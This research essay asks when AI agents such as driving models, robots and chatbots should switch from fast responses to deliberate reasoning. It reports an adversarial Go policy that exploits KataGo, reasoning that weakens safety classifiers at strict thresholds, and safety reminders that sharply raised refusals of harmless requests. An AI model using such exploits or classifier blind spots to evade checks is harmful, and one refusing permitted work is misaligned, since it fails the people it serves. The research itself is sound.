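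As with AdaThinkDrive, the pattern comes from labels. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, labeled 103,000 training scenes by complexity and risk. CAR-VLA learned to reproduce those labels, and a tenth of its reward in the final training stage depends on naming the right category and producing reasoning like the larger model's. CAR-VLA loses the same part of the reward for labeling a dangerous scene safe as for labeling a safe scene dangerous, though the consequences on the road are very different.

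CAR-VLA scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, slightly above AdaThinkDrive. Both had a no-collision score of 98.4, and CAR-VLA's time-to-collision score was 95.0 against AdaThinkDrive's 95.2. So far, adding a risk score hasn't produced a measurable reduction in collisions on this benchmark. However, the two systems use different base models and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the risk score. An average over all scenes could also hide an improvement in high-risk ones. If those made up 5% of scenes, a 2-point gain in them would raise the overall score by only 0.1.

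Such an improvement should be easier to see on Navhard, a harder test set where collisions are much more common. CAR-VLA had the best overall score of the systems compared, at 35.0. The runner-up, GuideFlow, which doesn't use a language model, scored 27.1. But GuideFlow had the better no-collision score in the second, more difficult stage, 87.3 to CAR-VLA's 79.0. CAR-VLA's overall advantage came largely from staying on the road and making progress.

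Chen and colleagues also describe a scene from their own recordings in which a pedestrian crosses in front of a car. AutoVLA, an earlier model that also decides whether to reason, classified the scene as straightforward and planned to drive on. Its planned path was 9.5 meters from the recorded one on average. CAR-VLA identified the risk, wrote its short hazard report and planned to brake, with an average error of 1.3 meters. This is the behavior one would want, but it is a single example that the researchers selected. Their ablation experiments vary the reward and the early training but don't remove the risk score or force the model to answer high-risk scenes directly, so we don't know how much the hazard report contributes.

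### What a test of escalation would have to measure

Suppose researchers want to know whether a controller escalates where a mistake would do serious harm. They would need to run both modes from the same moment, many times, and record what happens to the people on the road. The scenes that matter most are those in which the direct answer leads to a serious collision and the reasoned one doesn't. The central measurement is

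P( controller reasons | direct answer crashes, reasoned answer does not ).

To test whether an adaptive driving system deliberates in response to danger, researchers would compare how often its controller reasons in dangerous scenes with how often it reasons in harmless scenes of the same complexity. Without that comparison, a controller that responds to crowded junctions could appear to respond to danger. They would also have to count the scenes where the direct answer is safe and the reasoned one leads to a crash, since reasoning does harm there. During the test, other road users would have to react to the car, and the clock would have to keep running while the model reasons.

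Average scores can't replace this measurement, because rare accidents barely affect them. Suppose that in 1% of scenes, only reasoning prevents a crash. A controller that answers directly in all of those scenes and chooses correctly everywhere else would lose only about 0.9 points out of 100 on NAVSIM. That is also the gap between STEER's score of 91.2 and AdaThinkDrive's 90.3.

Part of the test would take little extra work. STEER's developers ran both modes on every test scene to check its choices, so they could have counted the scenes in which only one mode crashed. The outputs they kept contain averages but no collision counts. Such a count would be limited because NAVSIM's traffic doesn't react to the car, but it would still be better evidence about escalation than the overall score.

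Rong and colleagues describe GovernorVLA, which Foutter and colleagues presented at a robotics workshop in 2026, as a learned controller that switches to a slower reasoning policy when it predicts a large error in the car's path. As described, it detects likely mistakes but would still need a measure of their consequences.

### The closest closed-loop evidence

The most informative experiment so far is Ling and colleagues' study in CARLA, a driving simulator where other traffic responds and errors accumulate. They tested SimLingo, a driving model that normally writes a description of the scene before every action, with and without this text on the 220 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark. Each route contains one safety-critical event, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in. The text improved results on 14.5% of routes, worsened them on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest.

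They then trained a small controller, called a gate, to decide at every frame whether SimLingo should write. The gate's input is SimLingo's internal activity just before it would start writing. The training labels come from about 400 other routes, which SimLingo drove five times with writing and five times without. A route was labeled as favoring writing only if writing raised the success rate by more than 10 percentage points.

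| SimLingo writes | Share of frames with text | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 67.3% |
| Never | 0% | 69.6% |
| At random | 50% | 71.0% |
| When a gate trained on complexity labels predicts a complex scene | 17% | 71.4% |
| When the trained gate predicts a benefit | 21% | 76.2% |

Scene complexity was hardly better than chance at predicting when reasoning helps, even in a simulator where mistakes have consequences. This is a serious problem for designs that use complexity to decide when to reason. The right moments to reason also depend on the driving model. SimLingo completed 71.6% of routes with a gate trained for a different model, little more than when it reasoned at random moments.

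One of the gate's largest effects was on routes that test emergency braking, where the success rate rose from 81.7% to 93.3%. The gate could have improved braking by making SimLingo write when a hazard appeared, or by stopping it from writing text that made it brake late, so this result doesn't show that the gate triggers reasoning in emergencies. Ling and colleagues show where along each route the gate was active, but they group the routes by how much the text helped, not by how dangerous they were.

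The training target doesn't distinguish kinds of failure either. A route counts as a success only if the car arrives on time without any violation, so hitting a pedestrian and running a stop sign count equally as failures. The gate therefore learns where writing prevents failures in general. Since every route includes a safety-critical event, this probably covers many of the cases that matter, but the target doesn't train the gate to be more careful where the harm would be worse.

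The gate raised the success rate from 79.3% to 84.0% on routes with ordinary events, and from 55.0% to 59.0% on matching routes with rarer events, such as animals on the road or a completely blocked street. With or without the gate, the model succeeded about 30% less often on the rarer events. Choosing better when to reason did little to make up for what the model had not learned about them.

The experiment also leaves out what happens on the road while the model reasons. The gate cut SimLingo's average time per frame from 1.40 seconds to 0.55. But the simulation ran at about a tenth of real-time speed, which suggests that CARLA paused traffic and pedestrians while the model reasoned, however long it took.

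## When does more deliberation fail to make an agent safer?

Switching to search in a dangerous state makes sense only if searching makes the agent act more safely. Some results give reason to doubt that it does. Reasoning moved SAGE-Drive's plan further from the human driver's path in 46.5% of scenes, and language-model agents that replanned at every step tended to backtrack. Some failures also get worse as the agent searches more.

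### Searching well for the wrong thing

Search looks for the plan that scores highest on its objective. Suppose the delivery robot's fast policy takes the detour because it copied people who kept well away from ladders, while the robot's reward counts only time and parcels. The search simulates the nudge and correctly predicts that the ladder will fall, but chooses the nudge anyway because it saves 20 seconds. Switching to search makes this robot more dangerous even though its world model is perfect. AdaThinkDrive showed a similar effect in training, where a model that had copied human drivers became faster and more likely to collide as training optimized the driving score.

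A sound objective doesn't remove the problem, because search has to estimate how well each plan would do. The plan with the highest estimate may be the best one, or it may be an ordinary plan whose estimate happens to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased when taken alone. For noisy estimates Xₐ,

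E[maxₐ Xₐ] ≥ maxₐ E[Xₐ].

If all the options are equally good and the errors in the agent's estimates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 with three options, 1.54 with 10 and 2.51 with 100. Considering more options raises the highest estimate but doesn't improve the option the agent ends up with.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example in which this bias changes the agent's choice. The agent can stop and receive 0, or continue to a state with many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Stopping is better. But if the agent has tried ten of those actions once each, the best result will be about 1.44 on average, so continuing looks much better.

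The bias is more serious when an error hides a danger. Suppose the robot correctly values the detour at 80, and its search also considers plans that push the ladder aside. Each of these plans would actually topple the ladder, for a value of −900. The world model predicts this for 98% of them. For the other 2%, it wrongly predicts that the ladder will slide, and scores the plan at 95. If the errors are independent, the robot picks a disastrous plan 2% of the time when it considers one such plan, 18% of the time when it considers 10, and 87% of the time when it considers 100. Simulating each plan several times would help if the errors varied randomly between simulations, but not if the model always makes the same mistake about the same plan.

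The bias shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) confirmed this with recalculated results. Even with the bias, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice if the agent knows equally little about every option. To correct the bias, Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate back toward what the agent expected beforehand, and pulling noisier estimates back further. The theory of the value of computation assumes estimates that already include this correction, but the raw output of a learned value function usually doesn't include it.

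### Planning with a faulty world model

A model that is accurate on average can still mislead a search, because the search may choose actions for which the model had little data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model predicts how the level of a treatment affects an outcome. The model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments. However, the level it predicts to be best lies where data are sparse, and the model predicts a large benefit there when the real benefit is zero.

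*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats the problem more generally. Let J(π) be the return a policy would earn in reality and Ĵ(π) the return that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies,

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π),

so that an agent relying on the model would prefer the worse one. The paper proves that when the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, any model that fails to reproduce the true ranking must reverse at least one pair, unless it rates all policies the same. This remains true if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

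Some reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is

H(ε, δ) = ½ [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

Here δ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, and ε is the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps.

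Suppose the delivery robot's rewards run from −900 to 100, and the worst error in its model is leaving out a 1% chance that a nudge topples the ladder, so δ is 0.01. To exclude reversals of more than 10 points, a hundredth of the range, a designer has to set ε to 0.01, which gives a safe horizon of 1.6 steps. Even for reversals of 1,000 points, more than the injury itself, the guarantee ends at 11 steps. These figures describe the worst case, and many planners will do better. Still, a model can be right about 99% of what happens next and offer almost no guarantee about a rare, severe harm.

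A world model can be wrong about many things and still support good plans if its errors don't affect the decision. *VPFlow* (2026) trains a world model to predict how close the agent will be to its goal instead of its exact state. In a maze task, the predicted states drifted from the ones the agent actually encountered, but the agent still planned effectively.

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) compared two models for an agent that has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. The models' total prediction errors differed by only 1%. The agent succeeded 97% of the time when all the error concerned irrelevant details, such as a distracting object, but only 37% of the time when much of it concerned things like the agent's position and the key. Errors about these relevant things did more damage the deeper the agent searched.

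Two of their tests resemble safety failures. In the first, they trained a model on 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it hadn't learned that the agent carries the key after picking it up. It therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. In the second test, a color signal showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard that ended the episode. Adding noise to the model's prediction of the signal cut success from 97% to 82%, and in the run they illustrate, the agent walked straight into the hazard. This happened even though the planner used the true reward.

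### Errors that search inherits from learned components

Planners often can't simulate every plan to its end. Many use a learned policy to propose actions and a learned value function, V̂, to estimate what will happen after the last simulated step. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, studied a robot-control planner of this kind called TD-MPC2. It scores a plan of H steps as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_{H−1} + γᴴ V̂(s_H),

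where the rewards come from the simulation and s_H is the last simulated state. If the ladder would fall one step later, only V̂ can warn the robot.

Lin and colleagues compared V̂ with the learned policy's actual returns. V̂ was 15% too high for a simple hopping robot with four action dimensions and 231% too high for a simulated dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61, it was 746% too high in one task and 2,159% too high in another.

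Planning can keep an agent from discovering such errors. An agent that simply followed V̂ would go to an overrated state, receive less than it expected and lower its estimate. A planner may see something better nearby and never visit the overrated state. In Lin and colleagues' small example, an agent that starts on the left can see a reward of 10 one step ahead and always takes it, so it never visits another end state that V̂ overrates. When the agent later starts on the right, the uncorrected estimate leads it to that state instead of a better one.

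Looking ahead makes the agent less dependent on V̂, but the guaranteed improvement is small. Planning H steps ahead multiplies the influence of errors in V̂ by at most γᴴ⁻¹, which is 0.98 for a three-step plan with γ = 0.99. Lin and colleagues got better results by training the learned policy to stay close to the actions the planner had taken, especially in the humanoid tasks. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists several later methods with the same aim.

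Planning during training can also improve the value function. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compares versions of TD-MPC2 trained with and without the planner. In the version trained without it, V̂ was far too low and almost the same for every episode. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, probably because the planner tried actions the policy would not have chosen.

Go is a good place to isolate inherited errors because its rules provide a perfect world model and winning is the right objective. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. KataGo's search uses a policy network to direct it to promising moves and a value network to evaluate positions.

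| KataGo's search before each move | Games the opponent won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% |
| 1 million simulations | 82% |
| 10 million simulations | 72% |

The last two rows come from 50 games each. Against a version of KataGo with an extra rule to block an earlier exploit, the opponent won 95.7% of games at 4,096 simulations. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it led KataGo into positions with a large circular group of stones that both networks misjudged. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before it lost the group, often until the move before.

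More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of the games at 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Adding some of these positions to KataGo's training worked better for a while. By 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against a retrained version that searched very little. But after the opponent trained further, it won 47% of games against the retrained network at 4,096 simulations per move.

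### Do language models decide more safely after reasoning?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether reasoning changes a model's decision to refuse a request. The study used 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,885 harmless ones and four moderate-size open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model answered every prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, and four classifiers voted on whether each answer was a refusal. The majority decision was the same with and without reasoning for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

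When the right decision is obvious, reasoning can't improve it, so leaving the decision unchanged isn't a fault in itself. The cases where reasoning did change the decision are more worrying, because no model got better on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three of the models tended to comply with more requests after reasoning, including harmful ones, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more, including harmless ones.

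Ri and colleagues also found that the models usually settled on a decision early. A simple classifier predicted the final decision from the network's internal state at the first reasoning token, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. In 15% to 34% of runs, the text switched at least once between leaning toward refusal and toward compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer. The remaining switches nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text implied. Written deliberation can therefore change a safety decision, though it rarely did in these models.

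Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, tried to make useful second thoughts more common. Their method, SafeRemind, inserts a safety reminder into the reasoning when the model becomes very certain of what to write next. With SafeRemind, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave safe answers to 90.5% of one set of harmful requests, up from 45.0%. This is strong evidence that changing a model's deliberation can reduce harmful answers.

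Ri and colleagues then tested SafeRemind on their own four models, and also measured how often it led them to refuse harmless requests.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, before → after | Refused harmless requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 80.8% | 6.0% → 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 32.5% | 21.2% → 44.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 33.3% | 38.5% → 70.4% |
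| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 21.3% | 44.9% → 49.2% |

The reminders made every model more cautious about both harmful and harmless requests. That may be a good trade, since refusing a harmless request usually does less damage than answering a harmful one. But the added caution doesn't show that the models got better at telling the two apart, and a designer can make a model more cautious without having it reason at all.

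Whether reasoning makes a model safer also seems to depend on the model's size. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests, and switched reasoning on and off in the Qwen3 family. Reasoning made the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) give riskier answers. With reasoning on, mid-size models refused more often and gave answers that were less risky and harder to act on. In the largest model (235 billion parameters), reasoning again made answers riskier. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to always help, which leads the model to reinterpret a malicious request as a reasonable one.

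The evidence for this pattern comes from one family of models and a single very large model, and a test with only harmful requests can't measure excessive refusal. The pattern also doesn't fit well with Ri and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B, which is near the middle of the range, tended to comply more after reasoning. They chose harder harmful prompts, which may explain the difference. If so, the effect of reasoning depends on the requests as well as the model, and designers can't assume that a benefit in one test will appear in another.

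### More accurate overall, but worse at raising alarms

A model can also use reasoning to detect danger, for example when it screens messages for another system. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that reasoning made such classifiers more accurate overall but worse when false alarms had to be very rare. When it could wrongly flag at most 1% of safe text, a version of Llama-3-8B trained to detect unsafe text caught 40.0% of it without reasoning and only 13.8% with reasoning.

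This is because reasoning pushed the classifier's confidence toward 0 or 1, even when it was wrong. In one example from a similar model, the estimated probability that a harmless message was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during reasoning. When the classifier is as confident in false alarms as in correct alarms, a stricter threshold can't separate them.

The disadvantage shrinks if the designer can accept more false alarms. At a limit of 5%, the reasoning version of the Llama classifier caught 46.0% of unsafe text. Reasoning also helped in some cases at the strict limit. On CovidQA, a test of whether answers about COVID-19 match their sources, the reasoning model QwQ-32B found 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without. Averaging the scores from the two modes raised this to 79.2%, and across the datasets the average generally did at least as well as the better mode. An agent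 that has already computed a fast answer could therefore gain by averaging its score with the reasoned one.

### Reasoning while someone is in danger

*MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026) presents models with situations in which the best move would be to stop working on the task. Each of its 150 prompts combines one of 10 algebra problems with one of 15 situations, from sitting in a noisy airport to falling with a failed parachute. The user mentions the situation, then asks for help with the problem anyway.

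As the danger increased, Llama-3.1-8B declined to do the algebra more often, approaching 80% of the time. Qwen3-32B almost never declined, and solved over 90% of the problems even in the most extreme situations. Telling it to put the user's safety first made little difference. Reasoning models often took 10 to 15 seconds to answer, so even good advice could come too late. Other models immediately told the user to call for help and then solved the problem, which is much better than ignoring the emergency, although the benchmark doesn't count it as declining.

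The experiment shows that delay can be a hazard in language models, but it gives weaker evidence that reasoning makes a model overlook danger. Lanzeray and colleagues compared different models, not the same model with and without reasoning. They also grouped GPT-4.1 nano with the reasoning models because it behaved much like Qwen3-32B, but OpenAI released GPT-4.1 as a model without a separate reasoning stage. Training to complete tasks could produce the same behavior with or without reasoning.

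A system that has to respond to emergencies should check for danger before starting any long computation, and give the urgent advice first. CAR-VLA similarly gives only a short hazard report in high-risk scenes.

### From written reasoning to search with a world model

These language-model studies don't test agents that simulate the consequences of several actions, so their results only partly apply to such agents. The finding about delay applies most directly because any computation takes time, though delay matters less where the agent can safely wait.

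The finding that models settle on a decision early applies least to planners that search. A planner that separately scores nudging the ladder and detouring around it will choose the detour if it scores higher, however strongly the fast policy favored the nudge. Written reasoning has no such mechanism unless training or instructions supply one. The difference narrows when the fast policy also proposes the plans that the search compares, because the search cannot choose a detour if every proposal pushes past the ladder.

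Chegini and colleagues' classifiers became overconfident as they wrote, while a planner becomes overconfident by choosing the highest of many noisy scores. In both cases, an agent that uses its final score to decide whether an action is safe enough will approve too many dangerous ones. A designer could correct for this by scoring the chosen plan again with a separately trained model, because a score that was high by luck will usually fall when the plan is rescored, though this would still miss errors that both models share.

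The size effect in the Qwen3 family has no obvious counterpart in planning. Gao and colleagues attribute it to a trained tendency to be helpful, and a planner has that problem only if its objective or value function contains something similar.

Search also has advantages that these studies can't measure. It can reveal a consequence that the fast policy never learned, such as a ladder tipping over. In Box Push, medium and long plans did far better than always reacting, but plans that were too short did worse.

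## How can safety be built into the decision to search?

A remedy for a reward that omits an injury may not help a robot that underestimates the injury's probability. The table applies five remedies to the three robots from the harm example. Each robot can nudge an obstacle (worth 10 if nobody gets hurt), take a detour (worth 8), or search first, which subtracts 0.5 from the outcome's value. The injury is worth −90 when the reward includes it. Its true probability is 0.01, but the third robot, which is overconfident, estimates it at 0.0001.

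| Remedy | Injury counted, probability right | Injury left out of the reward | Probability underrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Searches | Reacts | Reacts |
| Penalty: value the injury at −90 | Searches | Searches | Reacts |
| Limit: no action with more than a 0.1% chance of injury | Searches | Searches | Reacts |
| Objective: average of the worst 5% of outcomes | Searches | Reacts | Reacts |
| Rule: always search before nudging | Searches | Searches | Searches |
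| Random checks of 1% of decisions | Searches | Searches 1% of the time | Searches 1% of the time |

### A price on harm

The designers can fix a reward that omits the injury by adding a penalty for it. Once they value the injury at −90, the second robot faces the same problem as the first, so it searches too.

In principle, a larger penalty can also make up for a robot underestimating the probability of injury, unless the robot puts it at zero. The overconfident robot starts to search when the designers value the injury below −4,992, since 0.0001 × (8 + 4,992) = 0.5. But with that penalty, a better-informed robot that puts the chance of injury at 1% now values the nudge at about −40 and takes the detour by default. It still searches, because it can nudge if the search shows that doing so is safe, which gains 1.98 on average. If searching cost 2 instead of 0.5, it would take the detour every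 time.

A penalty also lets the agent trade injuries against speed. An injury scored at −90 is 100 points worse than a harmless nudge, and each harmless nudge earns 2 points more than a detour, so 50 harmless nudges make up for one injury. Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly (2016) argue in *Safe Multi-objective Planning With A Posteriori Preferences* that combining safety risk with other objectives in this way loses information, and that a planner should track it separately.

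### A limit on the probability of harm

One way to keep harm separate is to forbid any action *a* for which

P(harm | a) > δ.

With δ at 0.001, the robot whose reward omits the injury isn't allowed to nudge an obstacle that has a 1% chance of carrying somebody. It can take the detour for a reward of 8, or search and nudge only if nobody is there, for an average reward of 9.98 − 0.5 = 9.48. So it searches, even though its reward ignores injuries. The designers have to define an injury but don't have to assign it a penalty in the reward.

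The limit does not constrain the overconfident robot, whose estimate of 0.0001 is well within the allowance. Small risks also add up. A robot that uses its full allowance of 0.001 on each of a thousand separate decisions has a 63% chance of hurting somebody at least once.

A limit is useful only if the agent can estimate small probabilities, and ordinary search estimates them poorly. Eastwood and colleagues work with Monte Carlo tree search, which judges plans by simulating random futures. An industrial safety standard they cite covers components that fail with a probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the agent makes one decision an hour, the search would sample such a failure about once in every 100,000 to one billion simulations.

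Their planner therefore uses three models. The *process model* describes the task as a whole and can be approximate. The *mode model* identifies the system's current phase of operation, which determines the hazards that apply. The *risk model* for each hazard calculates the danger directly, so the planner doesn't have to wait for an accident to occur in a simulation. Before it simulates an action, the planner updates the risk models and drops the action if it is too dangerous. It also treats risk as a quantity to minimize when choosing among the remaining plans, using the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing risk until the expense of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

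This corrects a search that would otherwise miss the danger. The controller could also use a risk model that takes little computation to check whatever the fast policy proposes, and search only if the proposal fails. In both uses, the risk estimates must never be too low, and the mode model must be right. If the delivery robot wrongly concludes that it is in an empty building, it will switch off the model that would have accounted for the electrician.

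### An objective that weighs the worst outcomes

An agent can also judge each option by the average of its worst outcomes instead of the average of all of them. Financial engineers call this measure conditional value at risk. For the worst 5%, the first robot's nudge is worth

(0.01 × (−90) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −10,

because the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 1% with an injury and another 4% without one. If the robot searches first and takes the detour when somebody is there, the figure before the cost of searching is

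(0.01 × 8 + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = 9.6.

The gain from searching rises from 0.98 to 19.6 if the robot would otherwise have nudged. A fast policy trained on ordinary reward may well propose the nudge, and then 19.6 is the right figure. But an agent that also picks its default by the new objective would take the detour, which is worth 8 in every case. Searching then gains only 1.6, still more than the 0.5 deducted for searching.

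For the overconfident robot, the gain rises from 0.0098 to 0.196, which is still too small to justify searching. As long as the nudge is the default, looking at the worst 5% has the same effect as multiplying the probability of the injury by 20, which doesn't make up for an estimate that is 100 times too low. The lowest probability at which searching is worthwhile falls from 1 in 196 to 1 in 3,920. For the robot whose reward omits the injury, the gain stays at 0, because a nudge that hurts somebody scores 10 like any other and so doesn't appear among the worst outcomes.

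A stricter objective that judges each option by its single worst outcome would make the robots take the detour every time, without searching. The detour is worth 8 at worst. Searching first is worth 7.5 at worst, since the robot may lose 0.5 by searching, find somebody there and take the detour anyway. Always taking the detour is safe here, but in other settings the agent may have no harmless default to choose.

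Planning for a different kind of worst case addresses overconfidence more directly. In *Situated Decision-Making in Uncertain Environments*, Budd (2025) distinguishes methods that optimize expected performance across the agent's beliefs from *robust* methods, which optimize the worst case. Robust methods typically replace a probability distribution over models of the world with a set of models that the agent must be prepared for. If the overconfident robot still considers 0.0001 the most likely probability of injury but must plan for any probability up to 0.01, it calculates a gain of 0.98 and searches.

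Someone has to choose that set, and the set protects the robot only if it is wide enough to justify a search at the true probability. Controllers that account for uncertainty about the world model are also rare. Budd and colleagues describe metareasoning with an uncertain model as largely an open problem, and the one recent method they cite handles only small problems in which an agent chooses repeatedly among a few options.

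### Searching before listed kinds of action

The remedies so far all use the agent's own estimate of the danger. A rule such as "always search before pushing an object" doesn't, so it makes all three robots search. The rule works as long as it covers the action and the search checks for the harm. Without that check, the robot with no penalty for injury could search, find the electrician and nudge the ladder anyway.

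If 2% of actions are on the list, the rule adds an average search penalty of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 per decision, compared with 0.5 for searching every time. Many of these searches are a waste of time by the agent's own estimates. If a listed action actually leads to injury once in 10,000 times, preventing one injury takes 10,000 searches, with a total penalty of 5,000. Designers who adopt the rule are therefore valuing an injury at 5,000 or more, the same value that would have made the overconfident robot search. Unlike that value, the rule also works when the robot's estimate is far too low, or zero.

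In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) put the actions that the robot can't undo on the list. Their rover maintains an unoccupied lunar base using plans from a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots), which they treat as untrusted. If an action is reversible, the rover acts on the plan's assumptions, because a wrong assumption only wastes time. Before an irreversible action, it must verify every precondition, using the lowest-effort set of checks that settles all of them. These checks are mostly observations, such as reading a serial plate, rather than simulations.

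In one mission, a power unit has failed and the spare module listed in the inventory turns out to be unusable. The only working modules are in units that are switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs approval from Earth. A planner that acts on its assumptions removes a working module before the reply arrives, and the reply is a refusal. With the new rule, the rover sends its request and, during the wait of about five minutes, takes the failed module out of the broken unit, a step it can undo.

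The rover stores facts it has verified separately from information in the inventory or the planner's output. After each action, its sensors can confirm an effect, refute it or leave it undecided. If the result is undecided, the rover no longer treats anything about that effect as known. Huang and colleagues prove that if the measurements are correct, the rover never takes an irreversible action whose preconditions are false, however bad the planner is.

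In 21,000 simulated trials with correct observations, the rover took no hazardous actions under the new rule, but took them in 7% of trials when it always acted on assumptions. Its median run under the new rule took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when it verified the preconditions of every action. In more detailed simulations with unforeseen problems or successive faults, the rover completed 20 of 21 runs, while conventional software with procedures written in advance completed none.

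The guarantee covers only the preconditions and actions that the designers wrote down. Their list for the lunar base has two entries: removing a module from a live unit, and handing over cargo that then locks into place. Huang and colleagues also recall NASA's Mars rover Spirit, which broke through a surface crust in 2009 and sank in. Months of commands failed to free it. A rover can normally undo driving forward by driving back, so a list of irreversible kinds of action would probably have left out driving forward. Such a list works well for actions that are dangerous by nature, but poorly for ordinary actions that are dangerous only in certain places.

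OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, includes a softer version of the same preference for language-model agents. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for agents in September 2025 that include preferring reversible approaches and disclosing irreversible actions. These principles rely on the model to recognize an irreversible action, whereas the rover's rule runs outside the planner.

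### Checking the fast policy at random

Searching on a small random share of the decisions where the controller chose to react can uncover unanticipated mistakes, including those that every copy of the fast policy shares. It also keeps supplying training examples after the controller has almost stopped searching. Checking 1% of these decisions adds an overhead of 0.005 per decision. Running the checks later on stored situations avoids delaying the robot, but then they can't prevent the mistakes they find.

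Rare errors take a long time to find. If the fast policy makes a certain mistake in 1 of 10,000 decisions and the agent checks 1% of decisions, it will take about a million decisions on average to find the first instance. By then the mistake has happened about 100 times. Being 95% sure of finding it would take about three million decisions. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each face 100 such decisions a day would reach a million in ten days, while a single robot would need 27 years.

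Designers can find mistakes sooner by checking more often where they suspect trouble. Suppose people are in view during 2% of decisions and all the mistakes happen there. If the agent checks 20% of those decisions and no others, it runs fewer than half as many searches and finds the first mistake after about 50,000 decisions instead of a million. Designers should still check other decisions at a low rate, because their suspicion may be wrong.

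The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. A random 1% sample of a million messages would therefore contain about one such message. Besides measuring ordinary use, OpenAI tests its models on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because they are likely to draw out bad responses. These tests find weaknesses much faster, but their error rates don't apply to ordinary use, and the tests cover only the kinds of trouble that the people choosing the conversations had in mind.

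### OpenAI's routing of distressed users

OpenAI applied a rule of mandatory escalation in ChatGPT. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a *router*, a controller that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model for each message. On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because they followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate.

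This rule sorts situations by their consequences. A message from someone in crisis may be short, familiar and easy to answer fluently, so a router that tests only for difficulty could leave it with the fast model.

The rule annoyed some users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), and said the router switches models one message at a time and only temporarily. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* reports that many experts and users welcomed the safety features, but others found them overcautious and accused OpenAI of treating adults like children.

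On October 3, a month after the announcement, OpenAI began to release a version of its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, that it had trained with guidance from mental health experts to recognize and respond to distress. OpenAI found that this version did as well as the reasoning model on such conversations. If the user had selected automatic switching or a model without reasoning, the router now sent these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of to the reasoning model, so that people in distress would get a good answer sooner.

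So OpenAI first used escalation to compensate for a weakness in the fast policy, then sensibly dropped the extra reasoning once it had repaired the weakness. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new default model's responses met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. But those scores compare the new fast model with its predecessor, while the decision to stop escalating depends on how it compares with the reasoning model. OpenAI could detect any later gap between the two by continuing to run the reasoning model on a random sample of these conversations and having clinicians compare the answers.

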